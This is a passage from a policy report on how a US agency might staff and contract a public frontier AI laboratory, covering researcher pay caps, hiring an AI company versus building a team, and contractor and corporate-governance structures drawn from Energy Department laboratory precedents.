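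Some laboratories would hardly need to train models. The centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for the Commerce Department would mainly test models that companies had already trained. The federation puts the computing for such tests at millions of dollars a year, and thinks a prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions. An agency that wants only testing doesn't need a frontier AI company as operator, and has a good reason to avoid one, since the laboratory would be testing its own operator's products. The case for an existing AI company is stronger for the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory, because it trains its own models.

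### What money can buy

Frontier training needs computing power, code, data, user feedback, and people who have done it before, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to buy.

Chips and data centres are for sale, but the laboratory's budget of $10 billion a year would buy few of them by the standards of a frontier company. Anthropic has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, or 80 years of that budget, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, but the laboratory would be short of computing whoever ran it.

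Much of the code for training large models is free. Lockwood points out in *A critique of the call for public AI* that companies do much of their large-scale training with PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that anyone can help develop. But the companies keep their own refinements secret. Data is also fairly easy to get, since a laboratory can collect public text, license private collections and use the government's own records.

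Feedback is harder to buy because it comes from having customers. People who use a chatbot show the company where it fails and which answers they prefer, and the company trains its next model on this. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard calls this a flywheel, since better models attract more users. A laboratory that served only government staff would get much less feedback. It could partly make up for this by paying people to rate answers, or by training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

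An organization with enough money can also hire experienced researchers one at a time. It is less clear that those researchers would work well together as a team, and a government contractor would struggle even to pay their salaries.

### What researchers earn and what the government repays

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to the updated prospectus cited in Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). That comes to $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year, averaged across all employees, not just researchers. Two of the company's visa filings list base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, before bonuses and shares, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

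Most civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. That cap doesn't apply to contractor-run laboratories, but their pay is much closer to it than to Anthropic's. At the Software Engineering Institute, for example, the whole budget is about $186,000 per member of staff, so average pay must be lower. The figures below for new PhDs and senior researchers are the civil-service cap multiplied by two and five respectively, the multiples given by the Federation of American Scientists.

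| Group | Approximate annual pay |
|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute staff | Under $186,000 on average |
| Most civil servants | At most $200,000 |
| New PhDs at AI companies | Often $400,000 |
| Senior researchers at AI companies | $1 million or more |
| All Anthropic staff, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million on average |

An operator can set its own salaries, but the government reimburses each person's pay only up to a limit. The 2026 limit is $695,000, including bonuses and deferred pay (Shire and Buchanan, 2026, *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*). That is enough for most new PhDs but not for senior researchers. An agency head can approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers when the government needs them to keep access to critical skills.

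Pay below the limit must still be reasonable for the job. Under the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Guide* (2019), the department and its contractor agree in advance on the benchmarks for setting and adjusting pay. If the benchmarks for an AI laboratory were universities and other national laboratories, auditors could object even to salaries well under $695,000. An agency that wants to hire frontier researchers would need to include AI companies among the benchmarks.

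If the illustrative laboratory employed 1,000 people at Anthropic's average pay, they would cost about $1.28 billion a year, or 13% of the budget. The laboratory could afford that, but without exceptions, the government would repay at most $695 million. The operator would have to find at least $588 million a year elsewhere, nearly 30 times Sandia's maximum first-year fee.

An AI company could cover some of this by giving staff its own shares, as these companies already do on a large scale. Muppidi and Mascarenhas report in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $4.4 billion in one earlier year. A university has no shares to give, so the repayment limit would do the most harm to a laboratory run without an existing AI company. An official who prefers that route should get the exceptions approved before choosing an operator.

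### Whether researchers would accept less

Schneier and Sanders would turn failed AI companies into public agencies. They think staff should accept civil-service pay in exchange for a return to the companies' original public missions. Anyone dissatisfied could leave, if private companies could still afford to pay more. But the plan starts from a market collapse, which might leave few such jobs. In late 2026 Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so for now researchers can easily find better offers.

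In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build and run its own AI systems alongside private ones, and their proposal doesn't assume a collapse. They also want it to hire many more AI experts as civil servants instead of relying on consultants. They expect this "more affordable mission-driven staff" to build useful systems and judge private products better.

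Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, replies that no such staff exist in AI. Lockwood considers the workforce the biggest obstacle to public AI and argues that the government would keep losing people to industry unless it offered a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, as well as higher salaries. This criticism applies more to a federal agency than to a contractor-run laboratory, which can set its own pay and culture. Lockwood defends the Energy Department's contractors as a model of public-private partnership that Sitaraman and Pascal overlook.

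Some evidence suggests that researchers care about more than pay. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts, at much lower salaries, because they want more freedom to choose their research. According to jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens of millions of dollars or more, and care less about another million than about the mission and interesting problems.

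But the companies themselves aren't sure how much money their staff would give up for the mission. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Its leaders seem worried that staff put money before mission. A public laboratory could probably attract some senior people for well under their market pay, especially for safety research or work they could publish. It would be unwise to plan on hiring 1,000 people this way, particularly if much of the work were classified.

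### What public teams have built

The best recent test of working without an existing AI company is Apertus, a family of Swiss language models. Two universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first two models in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). They trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages.

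*Apertus* (2025) reports that the larger model used about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. One GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. The team estimated that, with everything set up properly, it could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $27 million. The illustrative laboratory could pay for more than 300 such runs a year.

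The machine needed a lot of work before it could train a model this large. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes storage bottlenecks and unstable connections between chips, and calls the result a first for academia at this size. Engineers from Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise wrote it with colleagues from the supercomputing centre and the universities. A public laboratory can evidently get this kind of help from its hardware vendors without having an AI company run it.

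In 2026 the Swiss team went on to make models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. This took less than 12% of the computing used for the original 8-billion-parameter model, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). In October the team released new versions of the two main models that can also understand images and sound (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The project had a core team of 23 people and more than 90 other contributors.

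The smaller of the new models follows instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including open-weight models whose developers don't publish their data. So a public team can do well on at least one skill without a large customer base. Overall, though, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models like Apertus still trail open-weight models. Those in turn trail the leading companies' models by some months.

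It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from missing know-how. The Swiss team also had far less computing power than a frontier company, and it used only openly available data, left out anything with a restrictive licence and respected website owners' requests not to use their text. A $10 billion laboratory would have much more computing power and could choose looser rules on data. Apertus shows that a public team can train a competent model cheaply, but none has yet tried to train one at the scale of the illustrative laboratory.

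The US national laboratories are a less direct test. The Federation of American Scientists describes large AI programmes at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, but these programmes aim to use AI for scientific discovery, which takes different skills from training a general model. When Los Alamos wanted to run a strong reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer, it used one from OpenAI.

### The argument from unwritten know-how

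According to jhallard, a frontier company's knowledge is mostly in its employees' heads. No one has a reliable recipe for building a leading model. Researchers choose settings partly by instinct, make large bets under time pressure, and sometimes get good or bad results they can't explain. The government could seize or buy chips, code and weights, but it couldn't seize this judgement. It also couldn't make people stay, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. jhallard expects that if the government took over a company by force, the best researchers would leave or work less hard, and another company would take the lead.

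The essay, prompted by the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, is about coercion. A company that had agreed to run a laboratory would face less resentment. But the point about know-how still applies, and favours hiring the whole company over recruiting some of its staff.

On the other hand, if researchers can leave a company whenever they like, a public laboratory can hire them too. The essay's examples show mixed results. Meta recruited top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with packages of tens of millions of dollars each, but by early 2026 it still hadn't regained a place among the leading American companies. Kabir reports that one recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left in September 2026 after a year. Anthropic, which was founded by senior OpenAI employees who left together over disagreements about safety, did reach the frontier.

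Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a laboratory without an existing AI company to run it should try to recruit a team that already works together, including its leaders, before recruiting individual stars. Anthropic's founders, however, also had the prospect of owning a valuable company. A government laboratory would have to attract a similar group with its mission and computing resources instead.

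### Whether automation changes the answer

jhallard also gives a counterargument. Every frontier company is trying to automate its own research, and if it succeeds, fewer people will matter. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard for a government to control. One with 15 executives in charge of largely automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. jhallard doesn't know how far this will go, and thinks the last 50 or so people might keep their influence indefinitely.

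By late 2026, automating research had become central to at least one company's business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. But Anthropic was still spending heavily on people. The staff costs that Kabir reports imply an average of about 5,300 employees in the third quarter, and a company that had largely automated its work would have little reason to pay so many people so much. This evidence is imperfect, because the total includes sales and other staff and doesn't show how many researchers are essential, but it suggests that a new laboratory can't yet assume it will need only a handful of experts.

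Even with complete automation, the government would still depend on the companies, because they own the models that do the automating. jhallard mentions that staff at xAI used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. A public laboratory that rented its research tools could also be cut off, and parts of the National Security Agency have already lost access to an Anthropic model. A company could also sell its ordinary models and keep the best one for its own research.

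Automation may therefore make it easier for a government laboratory to build a staff but harder for it to catch up with existing companies. A laboratory with 50 good researchers and excellent AI tools might do what 1,000 people do now, but a company with the same number of people would have better tools. If the laboratory relies on AI tools in this way, it should have contracts with at least two suppliers and be able to fall back on a model whose weights it holds, even if that model is some months behind.

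### The two routes for the example laboratory

In the illustrative laboratory, hiring an AI company would probably save about a year. Either route would start with about 18 months of setup, based on the Federation of American Scientists' figure for recent federally funded centres. An AI company might then need a four-month transition, as at Sandia, and a few more months to train a first large model with methods it already uses. A new team would need perhaps another year to recruit people, prepare the machines and make its early mistakes. These are rough guesses, and building the computing site could take longer than either route. In that case, a new team could recruit and practise on rented chips while it waited, and would lose less time.

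| | Hire an AI company | Build a staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first large model, if the site is ready | About two years | About three years |
| Starting model | The company's, probably under licence | A freely available model, or none |
| Annual pay for 1,000 people at Anthropic's average | $1.28 billion | $1.28 billion; under $190 million at the Software Engineering Institute's level |
| Pay above the repayment limit | The company, partly in shares | No obvious source without exceptions |
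| Likeliest failure | The agency can't replace the company | The models are worse than free ones |

The new team could also waste a major training run, which Belfield projects will cost $1 billion to $10 billion in 2028. A single bad run could therefore cost as much as a year's pay for the whole staff, or far more. An incumbent can waste a run too, but it has more experience of spotting trouble early. However, the agency would own everything a new team built from scratch and wouldn't need a licence for the starting model.

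An agency that needs models as good as the companies' best within two or three years probably has to hire an existing AI company or persuade much of one company's team to move. If it can accept models a year or so behind, or mainly wants to test models and do science with them, it should build its own staff. That would avoid most of the difficulties of using a commercial operator, and the agency could still hire a company later.

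An agency that is unsure whether it needs an existing AI company could run a fairly cheap test before committing to the $10 billion site. It could get the pay exceptions approved, offer jobs to about 50 people with frontier experience, and see how many accept within six months. If almost none do, a larger recruitment drive is unlikely to go better. If enough do, the agency should compare the laboratory's first large model with the best model that anyone can download. If the laboratory still can't beat the downloadable model after a second attempt, it has failed as a place to train frontier models, however good its other research is.

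## Choosing who signs: one company, a subsidiary or a joint company

An agency that decides it needs an AI company must also choose which legal entity signs the operating contract. The company can sign in its own name, set up a subsidiary solely to run the laboratory, or join other organisations in a limited liability company, whose owners (called members) are not normally liable for its debts. The choice largely determines whom the agency can hold responsible if something goes wrong and how easily it can change operators.

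The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists who owned each operator in July. Of the sixteen contractor-run laboratories, five are run by a university or nonprofit that signed in its own name, four by a company with a single parent, and seven by a joint company. For-profit companies own all or part of the operator only at Sandia and Livermore, so an AI company would be an unusual choice whichever way it signed.

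The table assumes that the agency uses terms like those at Sandia.

| | Company signs itself | Subsidiary signs | Joint company signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The company | The subsidiary, backed by its parent | The joint company, backed by every member |
| Who picks the director | The company | The parent | The members, under their own agreement |
| What the owners guarantee | Nothing extra, since the company is already bound | The subsidiary's performance | The joint company's performance, each member for the whole |
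| What the agency can see | The laboratory's records, once someone separates them from the company's | The subsidiary's records | The joint company's records |

### When the company signs itself

If the company signs the contract itself, the arrangement is simple and all the company's assets stand behind the contract. But the laboratory's staff, purchases and leases then belong to a company with other business, and someone has to separate them from that business when the operator changes.

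The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore this way until joint companies took over in 2006 and 2007. About 18,000 people moved from the university to the new employers (Eklund and Oakley, *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*, 2007). The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) found that the abrupt change in pensions and health benefits had hurt staff. The government also had to put $30 million into the pension funds at each laboratory. An AI company's researchers could lose more in such a move, because much of their pay is in company shares.

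For both laboratories, NNSA required every bidder to be a separate legal entity that existed only to perform the contract. An agency setting up an AI laboratory would have good reason to do the same.

### A subsidiary with a guarantee behind it

AT&T ran Sandia through a subsidiary, and Honeywell does so today. Under the Department of Energy's 2017 contract, running the laboratories must be the subsidiary's sole purpose, and it must have its own policies and procedures. It may use Honeywell's business systems, but only if a successor could easily take over the data in them. It must also keep the laboratory's pension plans separate from any plan that covers other work. These terms make it easier for staff to stay when the operator changes. Before the 2017 handover, Honeywell expected to keep all of Sandia's roughly 10,000 employees (Schneidmiller, 2017, *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab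 Contract Award*).

However, a new subsidiary has almost no money or experience of its own, so the contract makes Honeywell guarantee its performance. If several firms had owned the operator, each would have been liable for the whole contract, and the agency could have pursued whichever could pay. The subsidiary can't change its ownership without the contracting officer's approval. The contract also names a Honeywell official, senior to the laboratory's director, whom the agency can call. In 2017 this was the president of Honeywell's defence and space business, who also chaired the subsidiary's board.

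Honeywell chose the ten-person leadership team, including the director. The agency has some influence over such choices because it can compare the proposed managers when it evaluates bids, as it did for Los Alamos in 2018. It also approves the director's pay. Its staff can electronically access the subsidiary's management system and internal performance checks, which cover the laboratory but not the rest of Honeywell.

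The government repays allowable costs, so the guarantee matters most when the operator stops performing or runs up costs that the government refuses to repay. The operator remains liable for those costs even after a successor takes over.

For an AI company, the guarantee would need more detail. Sandia's operator must tell the agency if a guarantor enters bankruptcy proceedings, but by then the guarantee may be worth little. Anthropic has enough cash to make its promise credible today, but it might not for the whole of an operating contract, which can last ten years. If Google DeepMind ran the laboratory, the agency should get the guarantee from Alphabet, the group's parent, rather than from a smaller Google company. Subcontractors at Sandia don't have to give a guarantee, so on the same terms a cloud firm that supplied all the laboratory's chips would promise the agency nothing directly.

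Money would also be a poor substitute for what the parent supplies. If the parent withdrew its models, the agency might win damages and still have no model to use. The guarantee should therefore specify the models, computing and specialist staff that the parent must provide, and how long it must keep providing them after the contract ends.

### How Los Alamos and Livermore divided the work

Los Alamos National Security, the joint company that took over Los Alamos in 2006, was made up of the University of California, the engineering firms Bechtel and Washington Group International, and the nuclear specialist BWX Technologies. The same four formed Lawrence Livermore National Security, which took over Livermore in 2007. The university contributed research experience, and its partners were to bring expertise in security, safety, business services, construction projects and nuclear facilities.

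Each board had six voting seats and five independent governors, who could only advise. The university filled three of the voting seats, including the chair, and Bechtel filled the other three, including one with someone from the two smaller firms. The chair could break ties on most questions. The university nominated the laboratory's director, and Bechtel nominated the deputy. The member organizations themselves made some decisions, such as admitting a new member, and all of them had to approve any change to their agreement.

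Eklund and Oakley acknowledge that the joint companies had few assets and no significant expertise apart from the laboratories' own workforces. NNSA chose the companies entirely for their members' skills and commitments, and expected the members to oversee and support the work.

The members of a joint company share the fee and some losses. Los Alamos National Security, LLC's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* allowed the company to withhold money from its members to cover fines and costs that the government refused to repay. The agreement also covered deadlocks, confidentiality, limits on recruiting staff, and a member's sale, bankruptcy or exclusion from federal contracts.

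The clause on sales proved useful. URS was already buying Washington Group International in 2007, and AECOM later bought URS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026) lists the current members as the university, Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum. Ownership could change at least as quickly in AI, where SpaceX has already absorbed xAI.

### Why the fee rose

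Joint companies cost much more than the university had. The National Research Council gives these approximate fees:

| Laboratory | Operator | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California alone | Under $10 million |
| Los Alamos | Joint company, from 2006 | $60 million |
| Livermore | University of California alone | Under $10 million |
| Livermore | Joint company, from 2007 | $40 million |
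| Sandia | Lockheed Martin's subsidiary | $25 million |

NNSA told the council that it had raised the fees to attract industrial bidders, so most of the increase probably came from bringing in profit-making firms, not from having several members. But Sandia also had a profit-making operator, and its fee had stayed at about $25 million since 1993, so the agency may have paid more than it needed to. Livermore's fee has remained high. The joint company received $47.0 million in fiscal 2011, according to Exchange Monitor's *More Details on LLNL Fee for FY 2011* (2014). In fiscal 2025 it earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a local campaign group.

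The new company in New Mexico also had to pay a state tax from which the university was exempt, and both laboratories had new pension costs. The council put the total effect at about $100 million a year, but warned that before-and-after comparisons are difficult. Livermore's director estimated the extra cost there at $130 million a year, while the council estimated $70 million. Lower government payments into the university's pension system offset a significant part of this.

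Some scientists feared that managers would put earning the fee ahead of research. The National Research Council asked repeatedly for examples and received none, but it still warned that a larger fee, or one with badly chosen criteria, could do damage over time. Typically no more than 10% of the performance fee depended on the quality of science and engineering. On the same terms, the operator of an AI laboratory would earn its performance fee mostly for good administration.

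### Who answered for failure

Los Alamos National Security lost its contract over safety. Congress's audit office, GAO, reports in *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019) that the laboratory suspended operations at a nuclear facility from June 2013 to September 2016. The laboratory's faulty packaging of waste also contributed to closing a national underground waste store for nearly three years. Recovery at the store cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

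For 2014 the company received $6.25 million of a possible $63 million, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Nuclear Contractors Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* (2015). Its contract could have run until 2026, but it failed to earn the extra years and left in 2018. Losing about $57 million in one year and the chance of eight more years on the contract was a real penalty for the members, though much less than the cost of the accident.

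In 2018, NNSA gave the next contract to Triad National Security, whose members are the University of California, Battelle Memorial Institute and the Texas A&M University System. The change removed the previous company's industrial owners but kept the University of California, which had chaired its board and nominated its director. Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* reports that a university executive described removing the profit motive as key to keeping the university involved. Replacing only the industrial partners may have been right, since nuclear operations were their speciality, but an outsider can't easily tell which member was at fault, and this is probably the main weakness of joint companies.

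NNSA expected Triad's lower fee to save $76.1 million over ten years, but GAO noted that NNSA hadn't explained the assumptions behind the figure. Industrial firms still work at Los Alamos, but as subcontractors to Triad.

Performance scores don't show that either form is better. In fiscal 2025 Triad earned 89% of its available fee, Livermore's joint company about 91% and Honeywell's subsidiary at Sandia 92%, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. Most operators score around 90%, and Triad itself scored 91% the year before, so a gap of a few points means little. Very low scores are more informative but rare. GAO found that the department's operators received half or less of their available fee only three times from fiscal 2006 to 2016. Two of those cases involved the joint companies at Los Alamos and Livermore, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear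 Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09* reported, but two cases are too few to show that the joint form was the cause.

NNSA does try to keep the parent organizations involved. One of the six goals in NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Triad covered leadership, including the parents' commitment to the laboratory, and was worth up to $4.3 million. An AI laboratory could use a similar goal to reward a parent for sending good researchers and keeping them there.

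### Three AI rivals in one company

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google formed a joint company to run the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory, Google could contribute its data centres, and OpenAI its cleared engineers and experience at Los Alamos. Anthropic could contribute a strong research team and its work on automating AI research.

But the most valuable thing each AI company could offer is its method for training large models, which is also what they compete on. The University of California and Bechtel had different skills and sold different things, whereas three AI companies would have overlapping skills and a strong reason to hold back their best ideas.

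The members could pool all their methods, which would probably produce the best model but would also give each company its rivals' secrets. They could keep separate teams and compare only finished models, but then the joint company would add little. Or they could start from published methods and share only what the laboratory's staff developed there. This last option is the most realistic, though researchers would still bring what they knew with them. The joint company should employ the researchers itself, because staff on loan from a member would take the laboratory's methods back to that company.

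Disputes would also be harder to settle than at Los Alamos. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to let the other's chair break ties. The agency could break them, but then it would be making decisions it had hired an operator to make. A better arrangement would give independent board members votes, with one of them as chair, and leave the agency to decide only questions of security and mission. The member companies would also need to plan for the government barring one of them. The Defense Department's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows how quickly a company can fall out with an important customer.

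A joint company would make more sense with just one AI company in it. The AI company could lead the research, while a university or a nonprofit such as Battelle managed the site. Or it could take the role Battelle had at Livermore in 2007, as an "integrated subcontractor" with a share of the income, people in the laboratory's management and a non-voting seat on the board. Being a subcontractor would limit the AI company's power over the laboratory, but strictly speaking it would not be the operator.

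Early signs that a joint company was failing would include frequent tied votes, members sending their weaker researchers, and a director having to ask each member for permission to use its methods.

### Antitrust law

A single company's subsidiary raises few new antitrust problems. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other. Rivals that form a joint company can still violate the Act, and the Clayton Act can block their venture if it would substantially lessen competition. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses.

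The risk is greater because so few companies are at the frontier. Belfield expects rules on frontier AI to focus on only five to ten, so three of them would be a large share of the industry. Companies meeting about a joint model could easily end up discussing prices or release dates. Even a promise not to hire one another's researchers could be illegal unless the venture needed it. In 2010, Google and five other technology companies settled a Justice Department case over such promises.

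The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research ventures some protection. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The act has no expiry date. It doesn't give immunity, though, and it doesn't cover unnecessary exchanges about prices and marketing or most limits on what the partners research elsewhere. Three AI companies could probably use it to train a model together, but not to agree to stop training their own. It would be little help with the later phase of Belfield's plan, which combines the remaining frontier projects in a single partnership.

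Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act give stronger protection. Companies that make such an agreement with the government for national defence have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under it. The government must supervise the work, and the companies must keep records that antitrust officials can inspect. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed. Congress must periodically renew much of the act, but not section 708. The Energy Department began using it in 2025 to bring nuclear fuel companies together. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but the companies' promises in it don't create this defence by themselves.

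Before an agreement can take effect, the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. This might be the hardest condition to meet for AI, because the government could instead hire each company to run a separate laboratory.

### Separate laboratories instead

With separate laboratories, rivals wouldn't have to share methods or agree on a director, and antitrust risk would be much lower. The agency could compare their results and replace one operator while the others kept working. Los Alamos and Livermore are a partial precedent, since both design nuclear weapons. But the same four organizations owned both operators from 2007 to 2018, and the University of California still has a share in each. In late 2018 two people sat on both boards (University of California Regents, 2018). An agency that wants laboratories to check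 each other's work should give them different owners and board members.

The main difficulty with separate laboratories is money. If three companies split the illustrative budget equally, each would have about $3.3 billion a year. On Belfield's projections for 2028, that would pay for a few leading training runs a year at the low end of the cost range, and none at the high end. Each laboratory would be even less able to afford its own computing site. The laboratories could take turns on one government-owned site under a neutral manager, but they would train large models less often.

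For a budget of $10 billion, a subsidiary of one AI company, backed by a detailed guarantee from its ultimate parent, is probably the best choice. The agency could spend a small part of the money, perhaps $500 million a year, on a second laboratory with a different owner to test the first one's models. It should consider a joint company mainly when the bidder lacks a skill that a partner outside the AI industry could supply, such as running a secure site.

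## Getting the consent of directors, shareholders and security officials

The AI company's board has to approve the contract, whichever entity signs it. Shareholders probably wouldn't get a vote. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are all Delaware companies. Delaware requires a shareholder vote for a merger or a sale of nearly all a company's assets, but not for an ordinary contract or a new subsidiary. Shareholders can still respond by selling, suing or declining to invest again. If the laboratory does classified work, security officials must also check whether foreign owners could influence the operator.

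### What directors owe

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance three interests: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute doesn't assign weights to these interests, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same contract and both comply.

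Directors have a lot of protection. A court will treat a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Without a conflict, a failure to balance properly doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. This affects whether directors can owe damages personally, because Delaware lets a company excuse them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

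Members of the public can't enforce the balance, because directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its first public offering at $83 a share, with trading due to begin on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic 2026). At that price, a plaintiff needs 24,097 shares, worth about $2 million, compared with about $28 billion of stock in a private company valued at $1.4 trillion.

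Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation. Its directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for shareholders, and can consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. In 2010 a Delaware court threw out a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site craigslist because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's community mission rather than shareholder value. But courts also defer to informed, disinterested directors at ordinary companies, so Alphabet's board could accept a low fee if it reasonably expected the laboratory to bring in experience, recruits or later sales. Anthropic's board could do so even if it expected shareholders to end up slightly worse off.

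The two kinds of company differ most when someone is buying control. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery gave its first written ruling on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors in such a deal, in a case about the student lender MPower Financing. MPower was short of cash and took money from two existing lenders, whose combined stake could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that an ordinary board would have had to seek the highest price reasonably available. The court held that MPower's board did not have to, and dismissed the suit. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), such directors "can and must" balance all three interests.

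The ruling is only indirect evidence because an operating contract wouldn't sell control of the company, but the protection the court relied on covers any balancing decision. The shareholders also conceded that the directors were independent and challenged only the search for better offers. The court left open whether it might review some decisions more strictly. A suit over a laboratory would have a better chance if, for example, a director had a personal stake in the cloud firm that would supply the laboratory's chips.

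A board in that position should leave the decision to a committee of directors without such ties. A 2025 change to Delaware law generally protects deals that such a committee approves in good faith and without gross negligence. It covers both ordinary companies and public benefit corporations, and the Delaware Supreme Court has upheld it (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

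### Who controls each company

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Ordinary corporation |
| Who picks the directors | A trust picks most; the founders' share decides the rest | The OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, with two founders holding just over half the votes |
| Listed in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes |
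| Stake needed to sue over the balance of interests | $2 million of shares | 2% of shares | No balancing duty |

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share offering, describes two special shares that carry control but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

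Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote and normally can't change any result. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the vote, it is split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So if a contract to run a laboratory divided the founders badly enough, public investors could in effect choose the directors whom the trust doesn't pick. The founders' share also lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

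Employees hold a class of stock with votes on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An agency would therefore need the support of the trust's directors to get a contract with Anthropic approved, and the support of the founders and staff to keep it.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business arm and can remove them. It owned only about 26% of the business after the October 2025 reorganisation, so its control comes from special voting rights. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, let the reorganisation go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests.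 A foundation committee can require safety measures for a model or stop its release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

OpenAI's board could balance profit against public benefit when it considered the fee for a laboratory contract, but it could consider only the mission when it decided whether the site would protect dangerous models. The foundation's committee might also want to stop the release of a model that the government owned. The contract would have to state that the committee has no power over the laboratory's models, and OpenAI should check with both attorneys general before agreeing to this.

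OpenAI is still a private company. In June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In September Sam Altman said the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By 1 December it had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

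Consent would be simpler to get at Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the shares that carry ten votes each. If the two agree, other shareholders can't outvote them.

### What Anthropic tells investors about government work

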